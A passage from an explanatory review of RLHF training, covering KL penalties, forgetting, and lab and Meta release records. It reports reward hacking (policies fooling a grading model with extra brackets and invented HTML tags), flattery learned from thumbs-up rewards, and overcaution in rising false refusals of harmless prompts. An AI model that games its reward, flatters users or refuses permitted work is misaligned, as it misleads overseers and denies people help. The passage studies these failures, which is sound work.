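Here the KL penalty helped more than early stopping alone, since the runs without the penalty also stopped early and still did worse. The training algorithm may explain why this result differs from Gao and colleagues'. It made one update per batch, which made PPO's clipping unnecessary, so nothing limited how far the model moved in the runs without the penalty.

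Gradient regularisation gave the best result at every model size without limiting how far the policy moved. This is fairly good evidence that where the policy moves matters more than how far, at least for these models. The evidence for resets is weaker, because their large advantage on summaries disappeared on general instructions. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with other reward models, gradient regularisation helped most with the weaker ones, and resets did slightly better with the strongest.

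The gradient may also be useful for monitoring. In another experiment, where a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge. A developer could track the gradient without collecting human labels, although this would not reveal a habit that the reward model consistently overrates.

### Limits from both the original and the latest policy

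In PPO, the KL penalty holds the policy near the original one, while clipping holds it near the latest one. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these restraints conflict as training goes on. The policy has to stay where the two permitted regions overlap, and the overlap shrinks as the latest policy moves away from the original. They replace the two separate restraints with one weighted penalty:

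$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[A(x,y)] - \beta\Big(\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\Big)$$

A is the advantage, π₀ is the original policy, π_t is the latest policy, and α is the weight on the original policy. The two penalties together are equivalent to a single penalty against a blend of the two policies, proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α).

The exact solution shows how the two limits work together. If the advantages stay the same from one update to the next, then after k exact updates

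$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^k}{\alpha\beta}\,A(x,y)\right)$$

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the first update raises the exponent to a tenth of its final value. The policy never moves further than it would with a fixed penalty of 0.005 against the original, however many updates follow. With α = 0, the exponent after k updates is kA/β, which grows without limit, as it does with reference resets. A developer can therefore keep each update small and limit the total drift, but only if the original policy has some weight.

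The experimental results are consistent with this. As He and colleagues reduced α, the policy's scores improved and its responses became longer. When α was zero, the responses were needlessly long, and 8% lacked the marker that ends a response.

To test the double penalty, they added it to PPO and trained a model to be helpful. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model on 80.9% of prompts, and PPO with the double penalty and clipping beat it on 90.4%. Against ordinary PPO, the modified version won 60.4% of the time. They also developed a simpler algorithm that trains the policy on its own responses and gives more weight to the better ones. Its average win rate over the starting model across three tasks was 92.4%, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Most of that gap came from summarisation, and the two methods were almost equal on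 harmlessness.

The double penalty doesn't guarantee stable training. When He and colleagues combined it with a more standard reinforcement learning update, the reward collapsed partway through. They also tested it only within single training runs, where the latest policy changes after every update. A developer could try the same formula between releases, with the last release as the second reference. That would limit the change users notice as well as the total drift.

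Chegini (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, improved the reference model another way, by averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned models. The policy could move further from this reference without becoming unstable, and it consistently beat ordinary PPO in tests on three open models.

### Distance and forgetting

Researchers call the loss of abilities during RLHF the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured it in a 3-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful and harmless. The model repeatedly wrote several responses to each prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first, then declined.

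Early stopping and penalties on weight changes both reduced the alignment tax, but they also lowered the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF usually gave the best compromise, and a comparison with the KL penalty also favored averaging. Lin and colleagues then averaged different layers in different proportions in Zephyr, a finished 7-billion-parameter model. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small, but averaging happens after training, so a developer can test several mixtures before choosing one to release.

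*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) uses weight averaging in repeated training. In each iteration, the developer trains several policies separately, using a moving average of each policy as its KL reference. The developer then merges the policies, moves the result partway back towards the initial model, and starts the next iteration from there. This gave higher rewards at the same KL divergence with Google's Gemma models. Wolf and colleagues had less success mixing weights between rounds, but they mixed only one trained policy with its own starting point.

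Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Some were trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Others were trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting.

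Their R² of 0.96 comes from a much smaller experiment than the one on language models, where R² was 0.71. The researchers trained a three-layer network to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights was a much worse predictor of forgetting, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. The best predictor was the divergence averaged over the starting model's outputs. Averaging it over the new policy's outputs, as the usual RLHF penalty does, gave an R² of 0.93.

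Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would move the small network the least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it keeps the model close to where it started, partly by training on responses the model already tends to write.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across the paper's smaller Llama and Qwen models. In one case, reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game moved a Qwen model 34.9 nats and lowered its score on other tasks by 0.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same model on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions moved it only 3.0 nats but lowered its score on other tasks by 14.0 points. The distances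 come from different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who used distance alone would have rejected the update that caused less forgetting.

Removing the KL penalty hardly affected forgetting in these experiments, except when Llama models were being trained to follow instructions. The source of the training data mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting when the examples came from another model, or from the starting model before training. It caused little or none when the current model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting. This is a second reason to collect fresh responses in every round of RLHF, besides keeping the reward model accurate.

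On-policy data may do less to preserve a model's existing abilities when the reward comes from human preferences. Chen and colleagues used only tasks with checkable answers. Lin and colleagues also trained a model on responses it had just written, but they selected those responses with a learned reward model, and the trained model still got worse at translation. The two studies used different models and tests, so the type of reward may not explain the different results.

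### Why some developers drop the KL penalty

Several recent training recipes have no KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 don't use a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty when training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

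The main justification is that these recipes rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Unlike a reward model, a program that compares a final answer with the correct one stays reliable as the policy moves. The penalty then gives less protection but still slows learning.

Long tasks have also changed which distance matters most. The software that generates an agent's responses can calculate slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it, and the policy may change before a long task is finished. In TMax, the resulting instability grew after about ten turns and did not appear below five. According to Lambert, recent recipes therefore limit how far each update moves the policy from the one that generated the data, but let it drift from its starting point over many updates.

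*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contains a good test of whether this reasoning carries over to less reliable rewards. The researchers trained Qwen models on the same school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. Either a program checked the answers, or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded them after being given the correct answer. The table shows the policies' true accuracy.

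| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty held back the smaller policy and made almost no difference to the larger one when a program checked the answers. When a language model graded them instead, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability if trained without a restraint, and the penalty prevented this. Unrestrained policies had learned to fool the grading model by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

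A reward model trained on human preferences doesn't check outputs against a correct answer, so the argument for dropping the KL penalty doesn't apply to it. A larger reward model would probably be harder to exploit than this small judge, and might need a weaker limit on how far the model moves. That limit doesn't have to be a KL penalty, since gradient regularisation did better than the penalty with both rewards.

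A policy can get worse at some problems even when a program checks its answers correctly. The researchers also trained a policy on MATH and divided the test problems into five groups by difficulty. Without a restraint, accuracy on the easiest group rose by 0.9 points between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the other four fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points. With gradient regularisation, all five groups improved.

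Many chat assistants train on both kinds of reward, and a developer could apply the penalty only to prompts that a learned reward model scores. The policy could then learn from checkable answers without the penalty. This would not fully protect the penalized prompts, because habits can spread from one kind of prompt to another, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

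## Training records from laboratories using human raters

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published accounts of repeated training with paid human raters instead of simulated ones. The most detailed ones date from 2019 to 2024 and concern models that are now obsolete, but they still show what went wrong in practice and how people found out.

### Why OpenAI moved to batches

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters chose the best of four responses. They judged only the original model's responses in "offline" runs, and the current policy's responses throughout training in "online" runs. During each online run, the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. If the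 raters fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up.

Online labelling made no difference for the story tasks. It seemed to help for summaries, but the results were noisy. The table shows how often raters preferred the model trained online with 60,000 labels.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Offline model, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| Online model, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
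| Online model, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |

Each figure comes from 1,024 texts, so the random choice of texts would usually shift it by only a point or two. But doubling the labels probably didn't make the Reddit model worse, so the 40% most likely reflects luck in training. Luck of that size could also explain much of the lead over the offline models. Still, online labelling did better on both datasets, and the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate, which is some evidence that online labelling helped.

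Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended against fully online labelling. Labelling, reward modelling and policy training ran as one system, so a bug in any part broke the whole, and the team often had to switch back to offline training to find it. Label quality was a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that judgements typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the responses, which left the labelling company, Scale AI, little time to check its raters. By the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after.

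The checks also got weaker as the policy changed. Scale mixed in test questions with known answers, but these were all about the original model's responses. Once the policy's responses changed, raters could in principle tell the tests from the real questions. When the researchers later audited the labels, they also checked only questions about the original model's responses. In an earlier design, raters gave scores from 1 to 10 and adjusted their standards to the policy's current responses, so a developer watching the average score could have missed a real change in quality.

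The biggest problem the team missed was the summariser's copying of whole sentences, which by the end of training it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they could check a copied sentence quickly. The raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers disagreed. In an audit of Reddit summaries, a researcher and a rater chose the same summary out of four 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random guessing. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples.

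As a compromise, they proposed collecting labels in large batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. The developer can then check each batch before using it, but the policy trains for longer against a reward model that was not trained on the policy's latest responses.

Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach for their own Reddit summaries the following year. They also trained the raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. Raters and researchers preferred the same summary in a pair 77% of the time. Since the team changed both its schedule and its treatment of raters, the better labels can't be attributed to batches alone. The project also produced the garbled summary about gymnastics, so better labels didn't prevent overoptimisation.

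### The sign-flip bug

One of the 2019 runs went badly wrong while the researchers were asleep. In reorganising their code, they had accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever raters disliked. Such a bug would usually produce gibberish, but this one also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The result makes sense if the penalty was part of the reward, so that the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty but not for the raters' preferences:

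| Version | What training maximises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | E[r] − β·KL | Fluent text that raters like |
| Whole reward reversed | −E[r] + β·KL | Gibberish |
| Penalty reversed as well | −E[r] − β·KL | Fluent text that raters dislike |

The task was to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone, and raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent, and the researchers didn't notice until training had finished.

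The KL penalty gave no protection because it limits how far the policy moves but not the direction. In their sentiment experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty to keep the policy about 10 nats from the original model. If the original model wrote an explicit continuation once in 22,000 attempts, a policy that wrote only such continuations, in the same proportions as before, would be about 10 nats away. The penalty arguably made the outcome worse, since it kept the text fluent.

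Smaller optimiser steps would have led the policy to the same behaviour more slowly, which would have helped only if someone had woken up in time to stop the run. Fresh labels would not have helped, because the better the reward model learned what raters disliked, the more accurately the reversed reward would have steered the policy towards it.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater who saw something badly wrong stop the training run, an idea borrowed from Toyota, whose factory workers can pull an "Andon cord" to stop the assembly line when they see a defect. In an online run, raters read the policy's responses even when the researchers are asleep. The online system already paused when labels ran short, so letting raters pause it would probably have been easy.

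A developer would have to decide how many raters must ask for a stop before training halts. If one request is enough, and each of 50 raters has a 1% chance of wrongly making one on a given day, a good run will be stopped on about 39% of days. Requiring three raters to agree cuts this to about 1.4%. That rule would still have stopped the 2019 run quickly, because every response was explicit.

An Andon cord, which lets raters halt training when they see a problem, wouldn't have stopped the copying, because the raters liked it. It is also hard to use when ratings are collected in batches, because raters read nothing while the policy trains between batches. The developer needs either someone else to read samples during the run or an automatic check that doesn't rely on the training reward.

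### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues gave their raters new models roughly once a week for about five weeks, to collect the high-scoring responses that their reward model's training data lacked. The difference between two responses' scores predicted raters' choices well over the ordinary range of scores, but less well at high scores.

Better responses were also harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of comparisons from the earliest model, 70% of those from a system that usually wrote 16 responses and showed the one with the highest score, and 67% of those from the weekly RLHF models.

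Each week's policy started from the same 52-billion-parameter model, which Anthropic had trained to behave as if it had just read a set of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. Only the data carried over from week to week, so no policy inherited the kind of damage that Wolf and colleagues later saw when they continued training each policy from the previous round's.

Anthropic kept several versions of its policy in use at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, but mixing versions kept the comparisons more diverse. Mixing also let raters compare the versions directly, so data collection served as monitoring too.

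The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If one model leads another by Δ points, raters should prefer it with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means raters prefer the model 64% of the time. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Raters clearly preferred the models trained with the weekly data to those trained without it, but the weekly models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison of two policies, each with a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. For one policy, all the comparisons came from the earliest model. For the other, they came in equal parts from that model, the best-of-16 system and the weekly RLHF models. The settings were otherwise identical, and raters clearly preferred the policy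 trained with the mixed data.

This is good evidence that comparisons between better responses are more useful. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates, because the best-of-16 data could account for some of the gain. The raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought rater quality had probably improved, which may also have made the later labels better. The experiment doesn't show whether five weekly updates were better than one update with the same number of labels.

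All 22,000 comparisons collected in the weekly phase were about helpfulness. The Elo scores Anthropic tracked during training also measured only helpfulness, so neither would have revealed a decline in harmlessness.

### Where raters disagreed with the reward model

Raters found that the weekly policies improved during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. One of three explanations Bai and colleagues considered is that preferences may not add up along a scale. If model A scores 2 points of reward above B, and B scores 2 above C, raters should prefer the better model in each pair 88% of the time. The 4-point gap between A and C then implies that raters prefer A 98% of the time, but the true figure may well be lower.

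Another explanation is that the policy faced different conversations in training and in testing. In training, it added one response to a conversation that other models had written. In a test with raters, the two models being compared wrote all the assistant's responses, so the conversation could become unlike those the policy had seen in training. The remaining explanation is overoptimisation.

To separate these, the researchers ran the reward model on the same conversations that the raters had judged. This removed a large part of the gap, so much of the apparent overoptimisation came from the change in conversations. Counting only which response in each pair the reward model scored higher, and not by how much, made little difference. A developer who watched only the training reward would therefore have overestimated progress even if the reward model had been accurate on familiar conversations.

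Early in the project, about 20 raters supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic selected raters mainly for how well they wrote, not for the quality of their choices, and its researchers later agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The Elo scores reliably measure what these raters liked, but not whether the answers were true.

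### Llama 2 gets worse at rhyming

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Until the fourth version, it relied on rejection sampling, in which the latest model generated several responses to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned the next version on the response the reward model scored highest. The fifth version added PPO.

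At first, Meta trained each version of Llama 2 only on responses from the version before it. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines in poems, which Meta's researchers discovered by reading its outputs, not from a score. After the third version, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety.

Meta also checked the policies with another reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign of overoptimisation. In each new batch, raters compared the new version with the previous one. But an overall comparison can easily miss a fault in one skill. If 1% of prompts ask for rhymes, and the new version wins only 20% of those comparisons but 55% of the rest, its overall win rate is still 54.7%.

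The loss of rhyming ability probably passed from version to version through the training examples. Meta says that each version started again from the base model, so the third version did not inherit the second version's weights, but it was trained on responses that the second version wrote and the reward model selected. If the second version rarely rhymed well, or the reward model rarely picked its best rhymes, the third had few good examples to learn from. Restarting from the base model therefore gives less protection against such losses when the training data comes entirely from the previous round.

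To fix the problem, Meta added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. It reported a considerable improvement and said the change had effectively solved the problem. It gave no figures, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much worse the rhymes had become or whether they fully recovered.

The results of Meta's evaluations of the finished model also depended on the judge. GPT-4 preferred the latest version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters, on a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and the rest were ties.

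Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training in 2024. In each round, Meta collected new preferences, fine-tuned the model on selected examples and then applied DPO. Meta trained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far, but mainly used the newest ones for DPO. Raters compared responses from different models, and Meta gave the raters harder prompts as the models improved.

Some changes to the data caused regressions here too. A strict quality filter for programming examples lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many hard problems, so Meta rewrote some of those examples until they passed the filter. Fine-tuning only on short texts damaged the model's ability to handle long ones. Making 0.1% of the examples long gave the best results on both short and long texts. Meta was already measuring these skills, unlike rhyming.

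### More recent reports

Newer training reports describe similar trade-offs, often with automatic graders in place of people. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained for English and eight Indian languages. In the first round, its score rose by 36 points on MATH but fell by 19 on a test of finding answers in Indian-language passages, while rising by 12 on the English version of that test. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer, and several tasks accepted English or computer-readable output.

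Both changes may look larger than they were. The share of mathematics answers in the expected box rose from 55% to 92%, while accuracy among boxed answers barely moved, from 91.1% to 92.6%, so most of the gain coincided with a change in format. The reading test measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct 27-word sentence that contains all three words of a reference answer scores only 0.2 out of 1.

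A separate branch of the model, trained with more Indian-language tasks, did much better on the reading test. In a later round, Raj and colleagues trained that branch against a judge model, with a KL penalty that kept it near the policy at the start of the round. In one run, its reading score in one language fell by two-thirds. The judge was given the whole answer, so it had the information to penalise this. The researchers suspect that it scored fuller answers higher than short quotations, but they didn't test this.

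They recovered most of the loss by training the model, without any reward, to match the earlier checkpoint's word probabilities. This is a compromise between keeping a bad update and withdrawing it completely, and it is another reason to save old checkpoints.

*ABot-ER* (2026) describes six rounds of training for a model that reasons about physical scenes. A gain in one ability often came with a loss in another. The developers changed the data, the amount of training and the answer formats between rounds, so it is hard to attribute any one loss to a particular change.

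At Meta, Nie and colleagues kept adding new comparisons to the training data for their social chat characters' reward model and saw little decline in its accuracy on older batches. Its accuracy on logged conversations from all the batches rose from 65.2% to 74.6%.

As with Llama 2's rhymes, people noticed ChatGPT's mentions of goblins before any test detected them. OpenAI first counted them because a safety researcher came across a few and asked to include the word in a check of verbal habits. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Breaking results down by setting would have made the pattern easier to spot, but only once someone had thought to count mentions of goblins.

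### No comparison group

Unlike the simulations, these records involve real raters and, from 2022 onwards, large models. But none of the laboratories reports training a parallel version with larger steps or without monitoring, so the records cannot isolate the effect of either practice. Comparing the laboratories does not isolate it either. OpenAI held its 2019 sentiment policies to a distance of about 10 nats and had the worst failure, while Anthropic let its policies move much further and reported steady improvement. This does not show that limits on distance are useless, because a coding error caused OpenAI's failure and Anthropic's model was nearly 70 times as large.

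Companies also choose what to publish. These records include only regressions that somebody noticed, and in most cases the developer could also describe a fix. A laboratory that missed a regression would publish much the same report as one that had none, so the records show that regressions happen but not how often.

A laboratory that already restarts every round could test the value of weekly updates fairly cheaply. It could collect five weeks of comparisons from a single model, train one policy on them, and ask raters to compare that policy with the fifth weekly model. If both policies were trained on the same number of labels from the same raters, any consistent difference over several training runs would come from updating the model that wrote the responses.

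## Production systems updated with live A/B tests

Companies with live products can A/B test each update against the model it replaces, a comparison missing from the laboratory records. These tests show whether the update was an improvement, but they provide much less evidence about how large it should have been, because companies rarely try both a small and a large update from the same starting point.

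### Eight releases at Meta

Nie and colleagues provide the longest public record, which covers 15 versions of Meta's character model. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024. It released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025, about three to six weeks apart, and ran a seven-day A/B test of each.

Meta judged the releases on two measures of engagement. Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which the average user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them. The table also gives Meta's offline win rate, which is how often a reward model scores the new version's response above the previous version's for the same prompt. Some prompts came from users and others from internal testing by staff and contractors.

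| Version | Release | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | September | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | September | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | January 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
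| 14 | February | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight releases improved both measures, but their detailed results show that version 8's breadth fell slightly, by much less than the margin of error. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly improved both measures, versions 9 and 15 clearly improved one, and only version 12 clearly made either measure worse. That is still a good record for a product whose developers have no correct answers to check against.

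Some of the improvement came from new picture features rather than retraining. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and Meta estimated that this feature increased breadth by 1.7%, which was the release's entire gain. In version 10, the characters began sending pictures without being asked, and the researchers call this the main source of that release's improvement.

Depth is also a slightly awkward measure because it leaves out people who didn't use the characters. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each, and a better model attracts ten more people who send five messages each. The average falls from 50 to about 46, although everyone is at least as active as before. This probably doesn't explain version 12's result, since its breadth hardly changed.

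Each test compared a version only with the one before it. If the gains multiplied, the eight releases would have raised depth by 74% and breadth by 21%. But people may use a new version more in its first week just because it is different, then return to their old habits. The researchers attribute only part of the total growth in engagement to model updates.

### Version 12

Meta's training was meant to raise the score from a reward model. On user prompts, version 12 scored higher than version 11 in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest win rate of any release. On internal prompts its win rate was 43.7%, so version 11 scored higher more often. In the A/B test, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%.

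Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation. They say training pushed the policy to produce responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, and that the policy fitted the user conversations in the training data instead of improving more generally. The two win rates support this explanation, since a real improvement should have shown up on both sets of prompts.

Meta had another check, but it missed the problem that different prompts exposed. Besides the reward model that guides training, which scores one response at a time, Meta trains a second one that compares two responses and picks the better. The second model also preferred version 12 on user prompts, 66.8% of the time, presumably because both models had learned from much the same comparisons.

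The large step may not have been the only cause of version 12's failure. The researchers also cite that failure as a reason not to use predictions of user behaviour directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, which suggests that version 12 had done so. They found several faults in these predictions. For example, users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so training on thumbs-up encourages flattery. OpenAI also had trouble with a thumbs-up reward. Users also tend to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, which teaches a model to write long answers instead of asking. If version 12 changed both the reward and the step size, it is unclear which caused the failure.

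### The 65% limit

After version 12, Meta adopted a rule to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It also began treating a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning.

Although training aims to raise the win rate, a ceiling on it makes sense if the win rate measures how hard training has pushed the policy towards a higher score rather than how much the policy has improved. People's judgements before the launch suggest that it does. For versions 2 to 7, each new version's win rate against the previous one averaged 56.3% according to the reward model but only 51.3% according to human raters. The raters' margin over 50% was about a fifth of the reward model's.

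The 65% limit allows slightly less selection than picking the better of two responses. If Meta kept the old model but drew two responses and used the one with the higher score, this system would beat a single response from the old model 66.7% of the time. Each of the three responses is equally likely to score highest, and two of them belong to the new system. Version 12's 70.7% corresponds to picking the best of about 2.4 responses.

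A win rate of 65% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.14 nats, and 70.7% requires at least 0.27. These minimums are tiny, but the policy can move much further without changing the win rate. For example, if it only adopts a new catchphrase that doesn't affect the reward model's score, the win rate stays at 50% however far the policy moves. The win rate therefore measures movement in the direction where overoptimisation is most likely, and calculating it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. It can't replace a limit on how far the policy moves each round if the aim is to preserve other abilities.

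Meta's results offer little support for the 65% limit. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected it, but their table lists a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts for version 14. Version 11 was also over the limit, at 66.5%. Strictly applied, the limit would have stopped one bad release, version 12, but also versions 11 and 14, which were two of the three most successful. The three versions above 65% raised breadth by an average of 4.4% and depth by 8.8%, compared with 1.2% and 6.6% for the five versions below it.

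Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers mention keeping win rates below 70%. That limit would have stopped only version 12, but it is easy to choose such a limit after seeing which version failed. Eight releases and one failure are too little data to determine whether the risk rises sharply at 65%, at 70% or at all.

The gap between user and internal prompts looks more useful. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other release. There is a good reason for it to work, because it compares prompts like those used in training with prompts less like them. The evidence for it also comes from only one failure, but using it wouldn't have blocked any of Meta's best releases. A developer could treat a high win rate as a reason to run more tests and a large gap as a reason to hold the release.

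### Stale reward models and fresh prompts

Meta's reward models became outdated quickly, which makes overoptimisation more likely. The September 2024 model, already near chance on October's live chats, agreed with raters on 50.0% of November's live comparisons and 51.3% of December's. The October model agreed on 51.0% and 52.1%, and the November model agreed on 54.6% of December's.

Noisy ratings may explain part of this weakness. In a separate experiment, Meta had three people judge each pair of responses. Training a reward model on the new judgements left its agreement with a single person's choices at 59.0%, but raised its accuracy on pairs where all three people agreed from 66.8% to 70.9%. A developer who checks a reward model against single ratings can therefore miss real improvement, and may also overestimate how far an old model has decayed. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though,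 because reward models trained on a given month's data agreed with 61% to 67% of that month's live comparisons.

Meta also tested the value of fresh data directly by training two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, fresh prompts raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6% compared with old ones. The depth increase was roughly as large as the whole depth gain of version 14.

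This result is the best evidence in the paper for a short update interval. Meta's training optimises one response at a time, at the end of an existing conversation. If an older model wrote the earlier part of that conversation, the policy is trained on contexts it wouldn't have produced itself. The recent prompts may also have helped because users' interests had changed, which would favour fresh data even if the model had stayed the same. In either case, the result supports collecting data often, but it doesn't show that the policy should change only a little in each update.

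### Does monitored training correct itself?

Nie and colleagues conclude from the 15 versions that the process is "self-correcting", because measures that got worse in one version reliably recovered within the next few as long as the team was watching them.

The share of responses that broke a character's instructions rose from 17.9% in version 4 to 22.2% in version 5, then fell to 13.7% in version 6 and 5.8% by version 8.

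Other problems took longer to fix. The share of harmless internal prompts that the model refused rose from 17.0% to 29.0% between versions 4 and 5. It didn't return to its earlier level until version 10, more than three months later, and in the meantime Meta launched the product to the public when the rate was about 22%. On user prompts, false refusals fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4% in version 15.

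The account of emojis is harder to assess. The researchers describe a sharp rise in versions 11 and 12, which they say they reversed by changing the raters' guidelines and the training data. Their table, however, gives 15.9% and 16.7% of responses with emojis for those versions, less than version 10's 20.2%, and has no figures for later ones. (Their text and table also disagree about refusals, perhaps because they draw on different test sets.)

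In a small experiment, Meta removed every emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't earn a reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The previous version of the model wrote many of those messages, so a habit can pass from one round to the next even when it doesn't affect the reward model's score. Meta now cleans up the prompts as well as the reward.

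At least one measure that Meta tracked did not recover. Accuracy on the programming test MBPP fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a chat character, but it means that restoring a measure requires both monitoring it and deciding that it is worth fixing.

The team also can't fix problems it doesn't measure. Its table has no figures for whether the model answers in the user's language until version 13, five months after the launch. In that version, only 45% of replies to Hindi written in Latin letters were in the right language. The next version reached 90%, after the team had collected examples of the failure and corrected a bias towards English in the reward model. The repair was impressively fast, but it depended on people to find the fault, work out its causes and build new training data.

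Like the laboratories, Meta had no comparison group that took larger steps or trained without the monitoring. Some recovery would happen anyway, because a more typical version is likely to follow an unusually bad one.

Even perfect results on these measures wouldn't show whether users were better off. Breadth and depth would both rise if a character helped someone through a lonely week, but they would also rise if it kept that person from calling a friend. A seven-day test of engagement can't distinguish these cases, and neither can closer monitoring of engagement.

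### One reward at three strengths

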